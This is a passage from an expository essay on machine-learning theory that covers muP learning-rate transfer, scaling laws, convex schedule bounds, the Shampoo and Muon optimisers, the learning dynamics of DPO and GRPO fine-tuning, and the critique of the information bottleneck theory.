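| Standard, learning rate 1/n | e | e/n |
| muP | e | e |

Maximal update parameterisation, or muP, gives each layer its own scaling. In this example, the entries of v start with a variance of 1/n², and the learning rates are 1/n for v and n for u. The effect of each update then stays the same at any width.

Adam needs different exponents because each step changes every weight by about the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. In a network of width n, a hidden neuron sums n products of weights and inputs. The starting weights are random, so these products partly cancel, and weights of size 1/√n keep the sum stable. But the updates tend to line up with the inputs, so n changes of size η shift the sum by about nη. To keep this shift constant as the width grows, the learning rate for hidden layers must be proportional to 1/n. A developer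 who tunes a model at width 256 would divide that rate by 16 at width 4,096.

The general rules come from theorems about infinite width. Simon and colleagues explain that every scaling that neither explodes nor becomes trivial leads to either lazy or rich training, and that muP gives the rich kind. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Yang and Littwin with extending the theory to Adam in 2023, and cites later extensions to other architectures and optimisers.

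### What transfer saved

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. To choose its settings, they made a smaller version by reducing the width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They tried random combinations of settings on this small model and used the best one to train the large model. The search took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

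This comparison does not isolate the effect of muP. The researchers also retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings, and it reached a loss of 2.03, against 1.98 for the muP version. But they later found that the retrained model had mistakenly used a different form of attention. The muP version also used more precise arithmetic, because training kept diverging without it.

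A smaller experiment on translation gives cleaner evidence. With the same total computation, tuning a model a quarter as wide and transferring the settings gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Copying settings without muP made training diverge. However, settings that control overfitting do not transfer reliably, and the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training length is purely experimental.

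Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, say that many language models with public training recipes use variants of muP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Command A. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. The GPT-4 report cites a muP paper, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that it uses muP. Yang and colleagues describe earlier attempts to guess large models' settings from small ones as "hit-or-miss at best", though critics may be right that engineers could have found muP's rules without the theory.

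### Why transfer works at practical widths

The limit theorems are rigorous, but they do not explain why settings tuned on a small model work well on a large one. They suggest that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as width grows, but they do not establish how quickly. Yang and colleagues themselves called useful transfer a theoretical puzzle. The small model must be wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, but its loss must still be higher, or there would be no need for the large model.

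Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, turned this puzzle into a definition using two quantities:

- the loss gap: the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width;
- the transfer cost: the extra loss of an infinitely wide network that uses the settings tuned at width n.

Transfer is "fast" if the extra loss from reusing a small model's tuned settings on a large model shrinks faster than the loss gap as n grows. There is a proof that, given a large enough computing budget, tuning a small model and reusing its settings beats tuning the large model directly only if transfer is fast.

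Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so the extra loss from transferring an imperfect learning rate is roughly proportional to the square of the error in that rate. Suppose making a network 100 times wider cuts the loss gap by a factor of 10. If the error in the learning rate also falls by a factor of 10, the extra loss falls by a factor of 100, and transfer is fast. If the error falls only by a factor of 3.2, the extra loss falls by a factor of 10, the same factor as the loss gap, and transfer has no advantage.

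Ghosh and colleagues show that muP does not guarantee fast transfer. In one artificial task, the best learning rate for a two-layer network shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so the best rate for narrower networks was a poor guide to the best rate for wider ones. They conjecture that transfer works better in real language models because a few directions in each update produce most of the fall in the loss and largely determine the best learning rate. In their measurements on Llama-style models, the contribution of these directions hardly changed with width, while the other directions contributed more in wider models.

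Proofs exist only for much simpler networks. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that with μP, the best learning rate of a deep linear network converges to a nonzero constant as width grows. Under standard scaling, the best learning rate shifts towards zero.

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network with one trainable layer and let the length of training grow with the width. They prove that, under some conditions on the data, transfer is fast if the number of steps grows more slowly than the square root of the width. That square root is only 100 for a width of 10,000, whereas language models train for many thousands of steps. This limit on steps is sufficient but not necessary, so transfer may still be fast in longer runs. They also construct data for which transfer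 is not fast even though the best learning rate converges. This counterexample has little practical importance, because both the loss gap and the extra loss from transferring the learning rate are tiny in wide networks.

Experiments by Kosson and colleagues raise a more serious problem. In their language-model runs, muP's assumption about how updates align with inputs held only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that their batches contained about a million tokens, while their layers were at most 6,144 wide. The theory takes width to infinity, so it assumes that width exceeds the number of tokens in a batch.

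They found that weight decay controls the relative size of updates later in training. AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from updates, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). Suppose muP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the wide model's relative updates end up a quarter as large as the small model's, and the learning rate transfers poorly. Multiplying λ by 16 as well makes the relative updates end up equal, and the learning rate transfers well. The adjustment to λ therefore cancels muP's rule for most of the run. muP's remaining effect is a gentler start, which a suitable schedule of slowly rising learning rates could largely replace.

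This physics-like theory correctly predicted that learning rates can transfer, which was useful, but part of the mechanism behind the prediction was wrong for most of training. The theory's accurate predictions of results at the end of a run had not tested that mechanism. Kosson and colleagues found the error by measuring the alignment directly.

A purely empirical rule can also compete with muP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They found the best learning rates for models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula:

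best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

One formula for the learning rate lowers it by 14 per cent each time the number of parameters doubles, and by 22 per cent each time the number of training tokens doubles. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters were each trained on 500 billion tokens. Both did better on tests of general knowledge with the formula's learning rate than with settings transferred by muP. Tuning each part of the model separately, in line with the reasoning behind muP, brought almost no further gain.

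This result is evidence that muP is not the best method for every large model. But the fitted formula extrapolated only from 3 billion to 12 billion parameters, a factor of four, while Yang and colleagues transferred settings across a factor of 168. Zhou and colleagues also combined muP with separate rules for training length and weight decay, and for depth in the larger model, so their result does not show which part failed.

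### Scaling laws and the correction of 2022

Fitted formulas have influenced large models even more through decisions about size and data. The scaling law given earlier predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to trade one against the other. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

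best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and best D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The advice depends entirely on the fitted exponents. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5, so that parameters and data should grow equally fast. These exponents lead to very different plans for a budget 1,000 times larger:

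| Estimate | Increase in parameters | Increase in training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times | 32 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind had used to train Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better on most tests and needed less computation to run. Developers who had followed the 2020 exponent had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

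Researchers took longer to find out why the first estimate was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run. Two studies in 2024 gave other explanations. In one, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed that much of the difference arose because Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters that represent individual tokens out of their parameter counts. These make up a large share of a small model, and most of the models Kaplan and colleagues studied were small.

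Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then removed its discrepancy with the 2022 result by counting the computation in the final layer, shortening the warm-up period for small models, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size. Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of the run was not essential. The 2022 paper also had errors. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that one of its three methods fitted the data poorly and gave implausibly narrow margins of error.

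The episode shows a weakness of laws without derivations. The 2020 formula fitted its own data well, but researchers could not tell from the fit that the exponent depended on how they counted parameters and set up small runs. Deriving the formula would have required stating these conditions. But all the corrections came from careful experiments, because no theory could predict the correct exponent. Nguyen notes that regularities in deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies both on Earth and to the Moon.

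In 2026, scaling laws remain standard planning tools, and researchers fit them to more than model size, as Zhou and colleagues did for the learning rate. Developers deliberately depart from the 2022 advice of Hoffmann and colleagues, which minimises only the cost of training, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use. Zhou and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on 125 tokens per parameter, about six times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

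### Convex bounds and learning-rate schedules

Neural networks violate the classical assumption of convexity, yet bounds that assume it have predicted something that physics-like theorists had not.

Developers usually vary the learning rate during a run. In the popular cosine schedule, it falls along half a cosine wave. A newer schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final "cooldown". Engineers found by experiment that the loss drops suddenly when the cooldown starts.

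The convex bound of RG/√T given earlier covers the average of all the parameters that training visits, whereas developers use the final ones. In 2023, Aaron Defazio and colleagues proved a bound for the final parameters under any schedule. For a run of 50,000 steps with the best overall learning rate, it gives:

| Schedule | Bound on excess loss |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.5 × RG/√T |
| Constant, then a cooldown over the last 20% | 2.2 × RG/√T |
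| Linear decrease throughout | 2.0 × RG/√T |

For a constant schedule, the multiplier keeps growing slowly with the length of the run. A cooldown of a fixed proportion stops this growth.

In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) plotted this bound at every step and compared it with the measured loss of a language model with 210 million parameters. The two curves had very similar shapes, including the sudden drop. The drop also appeared in a convex problem with two parameters, so it does not depend on anything specific to neural networks.

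They then used the bound to choose settings. If a developer has trained a model for 50,000 steps and wants to continue to 100,000, the bound implies multiplying the learning rate by 0.525 for the additional steps, or by 0.375 if training continues to 200,000. In experiments with models of 124 million and 210 million parameters, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the rate constant. Getting the same improvement at the old rate would have required training for 6 to 7 per cent longer.

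The bound also implies that a linear schedule needs about twice the starting learning rate of a schedule with a 20 per cent cooldown. A search over learning rates for the smaller model matched this prediction almost perfectly. The linear schedule reached a loss of 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the best run with a 20 per cent cooldown.

Schaipp and colleagues admit that they cannot explain why convex theory works here. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, but they trained their language models with AdamW. They also had to assume that the gradients do not shrink towards zero, because otherwise the drop is not clear in the bound. The bound also disagrees with one fitted rule. For a run four times as long, it implies roughly half the learning rate, while the formula of Zhou and colleagues, fitted to a different kind of model, multiplies the rate by 0.61.

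This is a success for math-like theory, even though the theorem guarantees nothing about language models. Its assumptions are false for them, and nobody knows their value of R. Schaipp and colleagues used only the shape of the bound and checked it against measurements, as a physicist would. Their result is evidence that theorems with false assumptions can be useful in practice, and it supports the view that experiments should decide which ones to trust.

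### Shampoo and Muon

Theory has also contributed to new optimisers. Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced Shampoo in 2018 and proved a bound on its regret for convex problems. Adam rescales each weight separately, but Shampoo treats a layer's weights as a matrix. If G is the matrix of gradients, it adds up GGᵀ over the steps to form a matrix A, and GᵀG to form a matrix B. It then moves the weights along

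A^(−1/4) G B^(−1/4)

Singular value decomposition writes G as USVᵀ, where S contains the strengths of independent patterns in the gradient. If A and B include only the latest gradient, the two outer factors cancel S exactly and leave UVᵀ, in which every pattern has the same strength. For patterns of strength 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while this method moves equally far along both.

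Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out this simplification in 2024 and showed that UVᵀ is the direction of steepest descent if one measures a step by how much it can stretch the layer's input. Later that year they worked with Keller Jordan and others on Muon, which applies the same idea to a running average of gradients. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which are fast on modern chips.

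Jordan and colleagues took the form of Muon's update from theory but settled most of the rest by experiment. They developed Muon in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They tuned the approximation for speed and accepted strengths that were only roughly equal, because greater accuracy did not improve training. They also kept Adam for some layers. The Chinese company Moonshot then added a safeguard against instability and in 2025 used Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

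Muon may also change the problem that muP addresses. Kosson and colleagues suggest that it can keep the alignment between updates and inputs constant, which would make the size of feature changes easier to control. But Ghosh and colleagues found that Muon spreads the reduction in loss over many directions, instead of the few that seem to make transfer work with Adam, so it is unclear whether learning rates transfer more easily with Muon.

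### How the successes compare

| Method | Style of theory | What is false or doubtful for large models | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| muP | Limit theorems, applied heuristically | Infinite width; lasting alignment of updates with inputs | Developers of several open language models, probably some commercial ones |
| Scaling laws | Fitted formulas | That exponents carry over to new training set-ups | Most developers of large language models |
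| Bounds for schedules | Convex theorem, used as a heuristic | Convexity; plain stochastic gradient descent | Researchers, on models of up to 210 million parameters |
| Shampoo | Convex theorem | Convexity | Researchers and some industrial developers |
| Muon | Geometric argument, refined by experiment | That one measure of step size suits every layer | Moonshot and other developers of language models |

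Theory has been of some use for language models, since muP and Muon have both affected how developers train them. But there are few such examples, and apart from scaling laws, they concern how far and in what direction to move the weights at each step. Theory has had much less influence on the choice of architecture or training data.

Neither the physics-like nor the math-like style has clearly been more useful for training large models. muP, Shampoo and the schedule bounds draw on rigorous results, but developers apply all three outside the conditions of the proofs. These methods were useful because they gave definite advice that developers could test on a small model. The fitted laws also give such advice, without any theory, although the 2020 exponents show how expensive an untested extrapolation can be.

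## Fine-tuning methods that change faster than proofs

Developers have pretrained language models with the same basic loss for years, and theory has mostly changed how they update the weights. But in fine-tuning, researchers keep changing the loss. Fine-tuning is Ren's main example of an area where algorithms change faster than researchers can prove results about them.

### From TRPO to GRPO

Ren's case study concerns methods that grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. The policy is the rule that gives each action its probability. A language model is itself the policy, and an action is a token or a whole answer.

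| Method | What it does | Where it departs from earlier theory |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO (2015) | Limits how far each update can move the policy | The practical version only approximates the update in the proof |
| PPO (2017) | Replaces the limit with clipping, which removes the reward for changing a probability too much | Clipping discourages large changes but does not prevent them |
| DPO (2023) | Learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers | It usually learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own |
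| GRPO (2024) | Samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the average | The average replaces a learned estimate of the expected reward |

The theory behind TRPO guarantees that a cautious enough update will not lower the expected reward. Ren credits PPO with similar theoretical support, although PPO's clipping doesn't enforce the limit that TRPO's proof needs. DPO is equivalent to PPO in an ideal setting, but Ren doubts that this setting fits language models. For example, it is unclear whether a text and its next token behave like a state and an action in classical reinforcement learning.

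Later variants moved further from the original theory. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and SLiC stops separating two answers once the gap between them is large enough. Among GRPO's successors, DAPO sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately, Dr. GRPO drops a normalisation step, and GPG removes both clipping and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ren says all the variants appeared within a year of DPO and GRPO, in 2024 and 2025. These dates are slightly off, because SLiC and DPO are both from 2023, but the variants did follow quickly.

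The speed at which fine-tuning methods change does not show that the field needs approximate theory. A theorem about something all these methods share would still hold when the loss changes, while an approximate theory of one loss could become obsolete as quickly as a proof about it. Ren's own work with Danica Sutherland is a good test, because they try to explain several methods with one analysis.

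### How one example changes the prediction for another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply Ren's three-term formula to language models. It estimates how one training step on an example u changes the prediction for another example o. A model gives each option a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities proportional to e^logit. For a small step size η, the change in the log-probabilities for example o is approximately

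−η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

- The prediction gap G(u) is the model's probabilities for example u minus the target, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.
- The similarity K(o, u) is the neural tangent kernel at the current weights, also called the empirical NTK. It determines how strongly a step on u moves the logits for o.
- The normalisation A(o) subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

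Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits trains on an image of a 4 and gives it probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "9" and 0.1 for everything else. The gap between prediction and label is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so the step changes the three logits in proportion to (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). If the step size times the similarity is 0.1 for a similar-looking image of a 9, that image's logits change by (0.04, −0.03, −0.01). Suppose its probabilities were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The average of the logit changes, weighted by these probabilities, is −0.014, and subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of 0.054, −0.016 and 0.004. The probability the classifier gives to "4" for the image of a 9 therefore rises from 0.20 to about 0.21. Ren and Sutherland saw this kind of influence in a small network trained on MNIST, especially between digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8.

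In a language model's answer, the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland always take those earlier tokens from the recorded answer, as developers do in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They can then treat the prompt and answer as a single input and add up the influence of every token. For DPO there are two such sums, one pushing the probability of the preferred answer up and the other pushing that of the rejected answer down. These sums are still hard to compute, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each answer.

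### What the analysis assumes

The formula leaves out terms proportional to η². Ren accepts that these can matter over many steps. For example, a first-order formula misses self-stabilisation at the edge of stability.

To add up the effects of many steps, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. If learning an answer affects a paraphrase more than a random sentence early in training, it should still do so later, even if both effects have changed in size. Lazy training requires the stronger assumption that the kernel itself stays almost constant.

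They checked this directly on MNIST by computing the kernel for 200 images, 20 of each digit, after every pass over the training data. The results were messy for about the first 30 passes. After that, the kernel's size still changed a lot, but the ranking of its influence on different digits was fairly stable.

The full kernel takes too much computation for language models, so Ren and Sutherland calculated a lower limit on its size. They divided the squared size of the observed change in log-probabilities by the squared sizes of the normalisation and the gap, which gives at most η² times the squared size of the kernel. This limit stayed relatively stable for different types of answer during fine-tuning. That is weaker evidence than the MNIST check, because the kernel could change while the limit stays the same.

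### The squeezing effect

Methods such as DPO raise the probability of good answers and lower the probability of bad ones. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of a bad answer can have an unexpected result when that answer is already unlikely.

Suppose a model chooses among options A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one gradient step of size 1 on the logits penalises only D. The step lowers D's logit by 1 minus D's probability and raises every other logit by that option's own probability, so the logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The table also shows the changes if the step penalises A instead.

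| Option | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising D also lowers B and C, although the training step includes no negative feedback on them. D had almost no probability to lose, so more than 90 per cent of A's gain comes from B and C. Their logits rose, but A's rose much more, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In this example, an option other than D gains probability only if it started above 0.56. A second step would raise A to 0.89 and cut B to 0.08. Penalising A instead would raise all the others.

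Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a model with fixed features and a single output, they prove that the penalised option always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains. They expect but do not prove that likely options tend to gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and that the effect tends to be stronger when the model is more confident or the penalised option is less likely.

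*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in the same kind of simple classifier, which confirms that it does not depend on DPO or on language. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, where it blames squeezing for an "irreversible collapse" in which models stop exploring valid but unlikely lines of reasoning. However, the formula in that paper multiplies the push by the penalised token's probability. For option D the push would be only a hundredth as large as in the table, so the danger is greatest for errors that are still fairly likely. Ren and Sutherland likewise note that PPO avoids large pushes against very unlikely answers.

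### Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely

Several groups had found that long DPO training lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one. The loss allows this, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers:

loss = −ln σ(β × (change in ln π(preferred) − change in ln π(rejected)))

Here π is the model's probability for an answer, β is a positive setting, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both changes are measured from the start of DPO. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 50, the difference is 40 and the loss is lower than at the start.

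The squeezing effect may explain why both fall. In the usual "off-policy" form of DPO, people or other models wrote the answers, so both may be unlikely under the current model. Pushing down an unlikely rejected answer then moves probability to the outputs that are already most likely, which may include neither answer. DPO's pushes weaken as the answers separate. With β = 0.1, a difference of 40 makes them about 28 times weaker than at the start. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, argues that this is often not enough for "easy negatives", meaning rejected answers to which the model already gives a low probability.

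To test their account, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of other responses, including paraphrases, answers to different questions, unrelated sentences and scrambled words.

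In ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the results matched the analysis:

- The preferred answers became steadily more likely.
- Paraphrases became more likely at first and then less likely, as the pull from similar answers weakened.
- Scrambled words became less likely throughout.
- Preferred answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even as responses to the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

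During DPO, every type of response they tracked eventually became less likely, including the preferred answers. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. In one experiment this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from −130 to −90. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO also made the probability of the other responses fall faster, as the theory predicts for a more confident model.

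This is good evidence that squeezing occurs in real language models, especially because similarity to the rejected answer cannot explain why unrelated sentences and scrambled words lost probability so quickly. Squeezing may not be the only reason preferred answers become less likely. Noam Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to similarity between the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected answers, which means that making the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement", Razin's term, as two names for the same thing. It is clearer to use "displacement" for the fall in probability and "squeezing" for one possible cause, because different causes call for different remedies.

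Ren and Sutherland admit that their proof covers only the downward push. The upward push can cancel it when the preferred and rejected answers have the same preceding text. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work. They also did not track "on-policy" DPO, in which the model generates new answers as it trains, because a fixed set of test responses is hard to use there.

### Training on the rejected answers first

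The analysis suggests a strange remedy. If squeezing is worst for unlikely answers, developers could make the rejected answers more likely before DPO pushes them down. Ren and Sutherland therefore included the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning and then ran DPO as usual. They compared this with the standard method on the Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, using 1,000 test questions and two AI judges:

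| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model that had learned the rejected answers was slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect, but better afterwards, and the probabilities of other responses fell more slowly. This result supports the theory because trial and error would not obviously suggest the remedy.

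The size of the benefit is less certain. The judges disagreed considerably, and with about 1,000 comparisons a win rate of 51.5 per cent is within sampling error of a tie. The new method also trained on twice as many answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of squeezing. A test on one small model cannot show whether the remedy would help the much larger models that companies deploy.

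### Correct steps in wrong answers

GRPO trains on the model's own answers, which rarely have very low probability, so squeezing should be milder. But *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO can also fail to make correct answers more likely.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, six of them correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Each correct answer then gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore largest on questions the model usually gets right, and it applies equally to every token in the answer.

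Much of a wrong answer may be correct, however. In one example, a model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly and identified what to count, but left 29 out of the count and answered 8 instead of 9. Penalising the whole answer also discourages the correct steps it shares with correct answers.

Deng and colleagues measured this by making a single GRPO update on each question, always from the same starting weights. For some questions, the correct answers became barely more likely, or even less likely. When they removed the penalties for wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger. They also proved a theorem relating the problem to how similar the tokens in correct and wrong answers are, both in their internal representations and in the model's prediction errors. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and treats the internal representations as freely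 adjustable. Still, a score based on the theorem identified five or six of the ten worst-affected questions, compared with about two expected by random choice.

Removing the penalties altogether lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 per cent. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that penalties in DPO had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on familiar kinds of prompt, but did shape its answers to unfamiliar ones late in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise, though the effect on win rates was ambiguous.

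Deng and colleagues instead removed or reduced the penalty only for tokens that their theorem identified as harmful:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with selective penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The average score rose for every model, but the gains are small and the benchmarks are noisy. The largest model's whole improvement is equivalent to about five more correct answers on AMC, a set of 40 competition problems. The researchers also lacked the resources to train a DeepSeek model with enough room for long answers, so its answers grew shorter during training. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore better than the evidence that the remedy matters in practice.

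### How quickly proofs followed

Mathematicians have kept up better than Ren suggests. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), which appeared less than a year after DPO, proves that DPO training depends on how distinguishable the preferred and rejected examples are. In its case study, the researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model to agree or disagree with statements typical of various personas, training only the final layer.

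*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a method must meet a certain condition to counter displacement. DPO comes from an objective that rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. The penalty depends on a function f(t), where t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The condition is that f is smallest at t = 1 or above. Standard DPO fails it because its function, f(t) = t ln t, is smallest at about t = 0.37. A new loss that meets the condition reduced displacement in experiments and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. But the paper doesn't prove that the condition is sufficient, and its theory describes the best solution rather than the path training takes.

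Some proved results carry over from one fine-tuning method to the next, although Ren is right that nobody has a guarantee for the whole course of fine-tuning a realistic model with any of these methods. The proof of squeezing depends on softmax, which all these language models use, and not on the details of DPO. Deng and colleagues proved that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is a form of preference learning between two groups of answers, which connects it to DPO. The compression bounds of Zhu, Alur and Kang hold however developers fine-tuned the model, so they would still apply if a new training method came into use.

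Rapid change is therefore a good reason to study what the methods have in common, but researchers can do this by proof as well as by approximation. Ren and Sutherland, for example, proved that squeezing happens in a simple classifier, then used approximation and measurement to argue that it also happens in language models, where the similarity term takes too much computation to calculate in full.

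## Finding errors without proof, and proving results later

Ren and Sutherland used measurements to support the step from a simple classifier to language models. But a theory can fit the first measurements, sound convincing and still be wrong, and without a proof the mistake may be hard to find. Proofs can also be wrong, and Adam's false convergence theorem stood for about four years. Still, the risk is greater for physics-like theory, and critics can cite the information bottleneck as a good example, which is first on Ren's list of physics-like work.

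### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for summarising data. It relies on mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be a network's input, Y the correct label and T the activity of a hidden layer. A good summary T keeps the information about Y and discards everything else in X, so it should make

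I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

as small as possible. The number β sets how much prediction matters compared with compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both terms during training. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 neurons each and sorted 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. Telling all the patterns apart takes 12 bits, while the label carries about 1 bit. Each hidden neuron applied the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and counted how often the neurons produced each combination of bins.

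Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, the gradients from different batches mostly point in similar directions. Once the error is small, the differences between batches outweigh the average gradient, so the weights drift at random. They argued that this drift erases details of the input that the label does not depend on, and that the resulting compression is the main reason deep networks avoid overfitting.

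The theory was attractive because it linked training, internal features and generalisation using only two numbers per layer. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) counted more than 700 citations of the paper, which had not passed peer review. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still lists the paper as unpublished.

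### Saxe's tests

Andrew Saxe, who had earlier helped to solve deep linear networks, tested the theory with Bansal and other colleagues in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They ran the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice, the compression phase disappeared. Each ReLU layer's information about the input rose throughout training.

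They explained the difference with a single neuron. Suppose the input x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron outputs either tanh(wx) or max(wx, 0). Sorting the outputs into bins of width 0.5 gives the following amounts of information about the input:

| Weight w | Tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 1 | 1.98 bits | 1.44 bits |
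| 10 | 1.26 bits | 3.56 bits |
| 100 | 1.04 bits | 5.33 bits |

With a small weight, the tanh outputs lie close to zero and fill only two bins. With a weight of 1, they spread over all four. With a large weight, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so the output shows little more than the sign of the input, which takes one bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads them over more bins. In the original experiment, the weights started small and grew until many neurons' outputs were stuck near −1 or 1. This is enough to produce a compression phase, whether or not the network discards irrelevant details.

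The theory's other claims also failed. Tanh networks compressed about as much with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness, as with random batches. Deep linear networks could generalise well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data overfitted despite compressing. Saxe and colleagues did find some support for the original intuition. A linear network given 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones lost information about the useless ones. But this happened during fitting instead of afterwards, and the total information about the input still rose.

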